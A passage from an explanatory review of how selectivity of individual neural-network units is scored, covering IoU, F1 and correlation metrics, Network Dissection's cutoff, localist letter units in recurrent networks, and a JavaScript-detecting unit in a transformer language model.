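With a threshold just above zero, the Monarch unit is active for about 124,000 other photographs and inactive for 597,000, a ratio of 0.21. Its IoU is only 0.009, and adding labels at random would raise it to 0.011.

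### Units with known labels

Passing both tests is necessary but not sufficient for a good score, so Oikarinen, Yan and Weng added a second comparison. They took units with a known correct label, mostly output units, scored every pairing of a unit with a label, and checked whether the correct pairs scored highest. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing is near 0, Pearson correlation averaged 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87 and the area under the precision-recall curve 0.84.

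IoU, F1 and balanced accuracy as usually defined all scored 0.81, although balanced accuracy had failed the Missing Labels Test. A measure that fails a test can therefore still be useful for choosing among ordinary labels. The mean activation difference scored 0.70, and precision among the top inputs scored 0.67.

Cosine similarity changes when a constant is added to every activation, a flaw that neither label test detects. When the researchers added 1 to every activation of the bird units, it fell from 0.90 to 0.04, while the other scores stayed the same. The class selectivity index also depends on where zero lies on the activation scale. Pearson correlation avoids the problem by subtracting the mean first, so the paper recommends it over cosine similarity.

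These results may not carry over to hidden units, which have no known correct label. For the hidden layers in the label tests, the researchers used whichever class or group of classes had the highest IoU. This favors IoU in those layers, because randomly changing labels that were chosen to maximize a score tends to lower that score. Tests on simulated units don't have this problem, and they led to the same conclusion.

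### The Monarch unit and the 0.04 cutoff

At the Monarch unit's top-60 threshold, the counts of hits, false alarms and misses give

IoU = 59 / (59 + 1 + 1,182) = 0.048

F1 = 2 × 59 / (2 × 59 + 1 + 1,182) = 0.091.

The unit's IoU and F1 are both far below its top-60 precision of 0.98 and its class selectivity index of 0.92. But both scores have to be low at this threshold, because 60 photographs can include at most 4.8% of the Monarchs. With the top 100 photographs, 95 of which are Monarchs, IoU rises to 0.076 and F1 to 0.14. The best threshold is probably lower still, and finding it would require the full list of activations.

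Pearson correlation needs no threshold. For a class that makes up a share p of the inputs, it equals

(class mean − mean for the rest) × √(p(1 − p)) / standard deviation of all activations.

In the published figures for the Monarch unit, the means differ by about 37.6 and the standard deviation is at least about 3.8, so the correlation can't be much above 0.4. This is a clear association, but far below the 1 that an ideal on-off detector would have.

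Passing the label tests does not justify Network Dissection's IoU cutoff of 0.04, because the tests only show whether a score falls when the label gets worse. An IoU that falls from 0.05 to 0.03 passes, although 0.05 is already a poor match. If the same cutoff applied to whole photographs, the Monarch unit would meet it with its top 60 photographs, even though these miss 95% of the Monarchs. Gale's suggested standard of precision and recall both above 50% implies an IoU above 0.33 and an F1 above 0.5.

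*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) calls the 0.04 cutoff "surprisingly low" and points out that even the best example filters in Bau's 2017 paper reached an IoU of only about 0.3. But a filter with a low IoU for an object's pixels can still be good at detecting which pictures contain the object. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) describes a filter in a scene classifier with an IoU of 0.09 for airplanes. A threshold on its peak activation separated ImageNet's two airplane classes from all the others with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%.

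Balanced accuracy also overstates this filter's selectivity, because few of the pictures show airplanes. If its recall and specificity were both 85.6% and every class had the same number of pictures, only about 1% of the pictures above the threshold would show an airplane.

### A good label is not the same as a selective unit

All these scores measure how well a label fits a unit. Suppose a unit responds to every dog and every bus and to nothing else. The label "dog or bus" would get a perfect IoU, but the unit isn't selective for either class. A low score may mean that the unit is unselective or that the label is wrong. The best score over a list of single-class labels does measure selectivity, but only relative to that list.

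The result also depends on the probing dataset, the inputs used for the evaluation. IoU and F1 depend on how rare the class is, because precision does. A unit with a recall and specificity of 0.95 has an IoU of 0.66 in a dataset of ten equal classes, but 0.03 for Monarchs in Gale's data. These scores pass the tests because they depend on rarity, but this also makes them hard to compare across datasets.

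The content of the dataset matters too. In 2021 Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the sentences that most activate a BERT unit could suggest one clear meaning in one dataset and a completely different one in another. It is therefore useful that *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) reports results separately for different probing datasets. It also gives two pixel-level scores. The one resembling recall is detection accuracy, proposed in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units* (2021), and the one resembling precision is the share of a filter's activations that fall inside the labelled regions. Either score alone would probably fail one of the label tests, but together they cover both kinds of error.

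### Correlation over the whole range of activations

In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) used their preferred score in a study with human raters. Earlier studies had mostly shown raters only the images that activated a unit most, partly to save money. Labelling all the test images for one unit and one label, with three raters per image, would have cost about $600.

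The new study used 90 images per unit and two raters per image, for $0.72. A random sample that small would often contain no example of a rare concept, so the researchers favoured images that activated the unit strongly and that an image-text model had matched to the label. They then weighted each image to correct for its chance of selection. The top-and-random method also favours strong activations but lacks this correction. In a trial with known labels, the estimated correlations were off by an average of 12% to 16%, depending on how the researchers combined the ratings.

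Oikarinen and colleagues compared five methods of labelling units, using 100 random hidden units from each of two ImageNet classifiers. Labels from the best method had an average correlation of 0.19 with the units' activations, and the other four methods averaged 0.12 to 0.16. The best single-concept labels therefore accounted for about 4% of the variation in a typical unit's activation. The best method was the only one designed to fit the whole range of activations instead of just the highest, and they think this is why it did best.

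Rater errors probably lowered these figures. The raters were wrong about 13% of the time, and that error rate can produce more false labels than true ones for a rare concept. When the image-text model supplied the labels, the best method's averages were 0.24 and 0.30 in the two networks. With labels that combined several weighted concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", the average in one network reached 0.35. The low correlations could mean that the units are unselective, that they respond to things without a simple name, or that the methods missed better labels.

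*NeuronScope* (2026) also uses correlation, in language models. A simulator predicts a unit's activations from a proposed label, and the label's score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and actual activations on held-out data.

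## Selective units reported in recurrent networks and transformers

The low scores described so far come mostly from image classifiers. Researchers have reported much more selective units in recurrent networks and transformers, the design behind current language models. Some of these reports consider every member of a class, while others rely on a unit's 20 strongest activations.

### Holding several words at once

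Bowers's group thinks networks learn localist units to avoid the superposition catastrophe, in which words held in memory together blend ambiguously. For example, if a network represents each of four words with two active units, two different pairs of words can activate the same four units.

| Word | Active units |
|---|---|
| cat | 1 and 2 |
| dog | 3 and 4 |
| pig | 1 and 3 |
| hen | 2 and 4 |

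If the network holds "cat" and "dog" in memory together, all four units are active. But all four are also active for "pig" and "hen", so the later layers can't distinguish the two pairs. With one unit per word, the two active units would identify the two words. The University of Bristol illustrates the group's 2014 work with a similar example, in which people such as Monica and Joey each have their own unit.

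*Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information* (Bowers, Vankov and colleagues, 2015) followed up the 2014 paper *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* by varying the task and the vocabulary size. Each word had one of ten opening consonants, one of ten vowels and one of ten final consonants, giving 1,000 possible words. Pairs such as "ea" counted as one letter. The network had 200 hidden units, plus one input unit and one output unit for each of the 30 letters.

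Some networks received one word at a time and had to reproduce it. Others received lists of up to nine words and had to repeat them in order.

| Training | Words in training | Recall of new words | Localist units |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word at a time | 30 | 81% | None |
| One word at a time | 300 | 100% | None |
| Lists | 30 | Very poor | None |
| Lists | 300 | Almost as good as for trained words | 33 |

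Bowers and colleagues measured the gap between words with a letter and words without it:

selectivity = lowest activation for words with the letter − highest activation for words without it.

A unit counted as selective if the gap was at least 0.1, on a scale where activations run from 0 to 1. Four of the 33 selective units were less active for one letter than for all the others and got negative scores. With a minimum gap of 0.5, 14 units qualified, each for a different letter. Unit 18, for example, was active for every word with a "k" and nearly inactive for the rest. In five repetitions of the experiment, an average of 12.4 units had a gap of at least 0.5. Localist units again appeared only in the networks trained on lists from the large vocabulary.

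The proposed explanation for the effect of vocabulary size is that a network trained on only 30 words can often guess which of them produced an ambiguous blend. This guess favours familiar words, which would explain why the network could not recall lists of new ones. With 300 words, too many combinations fit the same blend for guessing to work, so separate letter units become useful.

This is strong evidence of selectivity. The researchers tested all 1,000 possible words, so they avoided the sampling problem that Plaut and McClelland raised about neurons. The localist test also covers every word that contains the letter, including the one that activates the unit least.

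The test was much easier to pass than it would be in an image classifier, though, because a word always has the same input pattern, while the photographs in an ImageNet class vary widely. Each letter also has its own input unit, so a hidden unit can become a "k" detector by copying one input, whereas a bus detector would have to be built from pixels. The task clearly matters too, since the networks trained on single words had the same inputs and learned no such units.

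The researchers also recorded activations for one word at a time, even in the networks trained on lists. The recordings therefore don't show whether a "k" unit keeps the same clean separation while the network holds several words, which is when a localist code is supposed to help.

Most of the network's code was not localist. Each word has only three letters, but about 14% of the hidden units, or 28 of the 200, had an activation above 0.5 for a given word, so most of the units active for a word were not detectors for its letters. Bowers and colleagues use the 14% figure to argue that a brain could have grandmother cells even if many neurons respond to each stimulus.

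### Whether small networks explain the result

Gale's group found no localist units in the sample they tested from AlexNet's hidden layers, and AlexNet's fc6 layer alone has about 20 times as many units as this recurrent network's hidden layer. The recurrent network's localist units might therefore result from its small size, or from the difficulty of learning the task with so few units.

To test whether difficulty was the cause, Bowers and colleagues trained networks with 100, 50, 25 and 10 hidden units on single words from the large vocabulary. The smallest network needed 10 million trials to learn the words, and the largest needed 100,000. No unit in any of the four networks had a gap above 0.5, and only one, in the largest network, had a gap above 0.1. So neither small size nor long training is enough to produce localist units.

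The two smallest networks, with 10 and 25 units, are weak evidence on this question because they had too few units for each of the 30 letters to have its own. The networks with 50 and 100 units are more informative because they had enough units but still didn't learn a detector for every letter.

Network size could still matter when the network has to remember lists. A copy of an earlier model with 75 hidden units, trained on lists of up to three syllables, had 18 units with a gap of at least 0.5. A copy of another model, with 200 hidden units and lists of up to nine syllables, had 12 such units. The two models also differed in vocabulary and list length, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of size. Isolating it would require training much larger networks on the same lists.

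### Silencing the letter units

Bowers and colleagues also silenced the selective units one at a time. They expected the network to fail on words containing the unit's letter and to succeed on the rest. Across the selective units, excluding the four with negative scores, the network failed on an average of 25% of the words with the letter and on at most about 1% of the others. This is a large effect for removing one of 200 units.

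However, silencing units with larger gaps caused fewer failures on average. The published results average to a failure rate of 16% for the 14 units with a gap of at least 0.5 and 33% for the 15 units with a smaller positive gap. The most selective unit in the network had a gap of 0.99 for the letter "i", but silencing it had no effect on words with an "i". Silencing another "i" unit, with a gap of only 0.42, made the network fail on all of these words.

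Silencing the first "i" unit may have done no damage because the second was enough. That can't explain the result for "x", which had only one selective unit. The network still recalled words with an "x" after the researchers silenced that unit, and they suspect the network had also learned a distributed code for the letter. So even a unit that passes the strictest test of selectivity may be unnecessary for the task.

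### Two units from recurrent language models

Two well-known reports are about selective units in larger recurrent networks trained on language. Radford and colleagues (2017) reported a unit that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and Lakretz and colleagues (2019) reported units that tracked whether a noun was singular or plural. Gale and colleagues list the 2019 paper among those that claim to have found grandmother cells.

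Both distinctions have only two values. If the two are equally common, a unit with a recall and specificity of 95% also has a precision of 95%, compared with 3% for Monarch butterflies in Gale's data. A good sentiment detector is therefore a real finding, but it is little evidence about whether networks have detectors for rare things.

### Units shared by separately trained transformers

Dravid and colleagues report that "Rosetta Neurons", units with close matches in separately trained models, become more selective as models grow. They explain this using another sense of "superposition", in which a model represents more features than it has units. Most units therefore have to respond to a mixture of features, even when the model processes a single input.

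In their simplified account, s is the variance in a unit's activation due to one feature divided by the variance due to everything else. If two models share the feature but have unrelated mixtures of everything else, and s is the same in both, the correlation between their units is

correlation = s / (1 + s).

A unit with s = 9 would have a correlation of 0.9 with its counterpart, while one with s = 0.25 would have only 0.2. Selective units should therefore be easier to match across models. But a unit that matches across models isn't necessarily selective, because two models trained on similar data could also learn the same mixture. Dravid and colleagues therefore had to measure selectivity separately, and they used different measures for language and vision.

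For language models, they measured how closely a unit's output weights align with the vector for each token in the vocabulary. Most tokens will have a similarity near zero, and a few may stand out. The score is the excess kurtosis of these similarities:

excess kurtosis = average of ((similarity − mean) / standard deviation)⁴ − 3.

A bell curve scores 0, and a distribution with a few extreme values scores much higher. The average score for the shared units rose with model size in all three model families tested, while the average for the other units stayed near 0.

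The score shows that a unit's output favours a few tokens, but these tokens need not be related. In a vocabulary of 50,000, a unit with a similarity of 1 to a single token and 0 to the rest would score about 50,000. A unit with a similarity of 1 to ten unrelated tokens and 0 to the rest would still score about 5,000. Raising the differences to the fourth power also removes their sign, so tokens that a unit makes less likely count as much as those it makes more likely.

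The calculation uses only the model's weights. It measures how a unit affects the next word, whereas the other metrics in this literature describe which inputs activate it. A unit could therefore get a very high score even if it promoted the same token in hundreds of unrelated contexts.

For vision models, Dravid and colleagues generated 50,000 images, 50 for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They showed the model GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated a unit, along with maps of where the unit was active, and asked whether a single visual feature explained all the responses. As the vision models got larger, GPT-5.4 judged a higher percentage of shared units, and a lower percentage of other units, to have one meaning.

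This is top-k precision, except that a model replaces the human raters and the result is a yes or no instead of a percentage. With 50 images per class, the top 20 can include at most 40% of a class, and GPT-5.4 isn't shown the rest. The instructions also allow a yes for a texture or a pattern with no simple name, so a yes doesn't mean the unit is an object detector.

When the researchers increased the number of images shown to GPT-5.4 from 2 to 50, it classified fewer units as having a single meaning. The gap between the shared units and the others stayed about the same, which supports the comparison between the two groups. But the share of units with a single meaning depends on the number of images, which is arbitrary, and Dravid and colleagues recommend using their scores only for relative trends.

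They also tested whether GPT-5.4 could apply what it had learned about a unit to new images. After seeing the top 20 images, it had to pick out the next five in the ranking from a set that also included five random images from the bottom half. It was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People scored about the same in Zimmermann's test with photographs, but they did much worse when the test photographs came from around the 99th percentile. In a set of 50,000 images, the 99th percentile is around rank 500, far below ranks 21 to 25 in GPT-5.4's test.

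### The JavaScript unit

Dravid and colleagues tested one shared unit much more strictly. The unit came from the language model Pythia-6.9B, and a language model had labeled it as related to JavaScript based on its 20 strongest activations on a large, mixed collection of text. They then tested it on CodeSearchNet, a different collection made up of functions in six programming languages. JavaScript makes up about 6% of the text.

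They ranked every function by the unit's average activation over the function's tokens, then selected functions from the top until they had about 16 million tokens, the true amount of JavaScript in the collection. For comparison, they used a unit from the same layer that had no match in the other model but had also been labeled JavaScript based on its strongest activations.

| How the functions were selected | F1 |
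|---|---|
| Shared JavaScript unit | 0.98 |
| Comparison unit | 0.09 |
| At random | 0.06 |

Because the selection is as large as the class, the wrongly selected functions contain as many tokens in total as the missed JavaScript functions, and precision, recall and F1 are all about the same. An F1 of 0.98 means that the shared unit missed about 2% of the JavaScript and that about 2% of the selected code was in another language.

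The test is stricter than the kurtosis score because it measures the unit's response to inputs, and stricter than GPT-5.4's judgements because it counts misses. The correct labels come from the collection. The researchers chose the unit before testing it on this code, so a lucky choice among many units could not have inflated the result, as it can when researchers choose and measure a unit on the same data.

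A language model had labelled both units as JavaScript units from their top 20 activations, but one detected nearly all the JavaScript while the comparison unit did barely better than chance. The comparison unit often responded more strongly to PHP, another language common on websites. An F1 of 0.09 corresponds to an IoU of about 0.047, which is just above the cutoff of 0.04 that Network Dissection uses for image regions.

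Dravid and colleagues also trained another language model on the selected code and measured its perplexity on JavaScript (lower is better). Perplexity was 3.59 with randomly selected code, 3.02 with code selected by the shared unit and 3.01 with real JavaScript. Code selected by the comparison unit gave 3.23, about 62% of the improvement that real JavaScript gave over random selection, even though that unit's F1 was very low. Selecting useful training data is therefore weak evidence that a unit is selective, probably because code in related languages also helps.

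### What the code collection leaves out

All the other functions in CodeSearchNet are in Python, Java, Go, Ruby or PHP. The collection has no TypeScript, a language closely related to JavaScript, so a unit that responded equally to both would score as well on this test as one that responded only to JavaScript. So would a unit that also responded to prose about JavaScript or to web pages with only a few lines of it. The result does rule out a unit that just responds to curly brackets, because Java, Go and PHP use them too.

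The F1 score also belongs to the unit's average over a whole function, which is an easier test than a single activation. A JavaScript function in the collection has about 276 tokens on average. Suppose the unit's mean activation for JavaScript tokens is only 0.3 standard deviations above its mean for other tokens. If the tokens were independent, averaging 276 of them would increase the difference to

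0.3 × √276 ≈ 5 standard deviations.

Real tokens in a function are related, so averaging would help less. But a unit could still separate whole functions almost perfectly even if its response to any one token poorly predicted the language. Averaging alone doesn't explain the result, because the comparison unit had the same benefit from it and failed.

The cutoff is also favourable, because the researchers set it using the true amount of JavaScript, which someone searching an unlabelled collection wouldn't know. At this cutoff the unit has an excellent false-alarm rate of about 0.13%. But if JavaScript made up only 0.1% of a collection and the unit's hit rate and false-alarm rate stayed the same, precision would fall to a little over 40%.

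Finally, this is one unit, which the researchers chose because it responded especially strongly to JavaScript-related text. Their examples suggest that other shared units are similarly selective, but they show only the strongest activations. The comparison unit is a good reason to compute F1 scores for those other units too.

### Scoring the same 20 images twice

Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) also rely on strong activations alone in *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm*. They train a small network to interpret the output of CLIP, a model that relates images to text, and describe the resulting units as "monosemantic", meaning that each one responds to a single concept.

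1. Find the 20 images that most activate each unit.
2. Measure how similar these images are to one another, and keep the units with the most similar images.
3. Have a language model describe each image, then write one sentence about what the 20 images have in common.
4. Give the sentence and the 20 descriptions to two language models, which decide whether the sentence fits each description.

The score, which is the share of images that fit the theme, averaged 0.829 with one model and 0.824 with the other across 430 units. The two models agreed on 91% of the images. The score is again top-k precision with a theme chosen after seeing the images, much like Zhou's original test with human raters.

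The second step makes a high score more likely, because a unit's top images are easiest to summarize when they look alike. The agreement between the two models shows that they process the descriptions similarly, but it doesn't make the choice of units or images any less favourable.

The test includes no images that the sentence should fail to match, so a sentence such as "the image shows an object" could get a perfect score, and one that fitted half of all images would seem to describe the unit precisely. Scoring the same sentence on random images would catch this, but the test would still miss images that should activate the unit and don't. For example, one reported unit responds to pictures with water in the background, but its score doesn't measure how many other pictures with water fail to activate it.

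*Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter, 2026) has a similar problem with products from an online shop. Its recommendation model describes each product with 20 numbers. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, learns to reproduce those numbers from 50 units of its own, only a few of which are active at a time.

Alfasi and colleagues score a unit by the average similarity of the products that activate it strongly, and they chose the autoencoder's training settings to maximize this score. They calculate similarity from the same 20 numbers that the autoencoder receives as input. Products with similar numbers tend to activate the same units, so some similarity among a unit's top products is almost guaranteed. In less circular parts of the study, they compare the units with product categories that the autoencoder never saw, and show that changing a group of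 units associated with women's clothing changes the mix of recommendations.

### Other datasets and weaker activations

A unit's top inputs can suggest different concepts in different datasets, as Bolukbasi and colleagues found for BERT in 2021. The comparison unit from the JavaScript test may be a more recent example. Its top inputs suggested JavaScript in a mixed collection of text, but often PHP in a collection of code.

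Dravid and colleagues acknowledge that their judgements depend on the inputs and on how broad a concept may be. Their example is a unit that responds to cats and dogs, which has one meaning if the concept is "mammals" and two if each species counts separately. A dataset with no other mammals couldn't show whether the unit responds to mammals in general.

Testing on several datasets still misses a unit's weaker activations if each test uses only the inputs that activate the unit most. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic examined the full range of activations for units, which they call features, of a sparse autoencoder trained on a language model's activations. For a feature that responds to Arabic script, they compared its activation at every level with a separate estimate of how likely the text was to be Arabic. This comparison requires an independent way to recognize the concept,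 which is easy for Arabic script but much harder for one such as "things that fasten or link".

Human raters can provide the labels when no such shortcut exists. Oikarinen and colleagues paid $0.72 per unit and label to cover the whole range of activations. At that rate, checking one label for each of the 430 units that Tang and colleagues scored on each unit's top 20 images would cost about $310.
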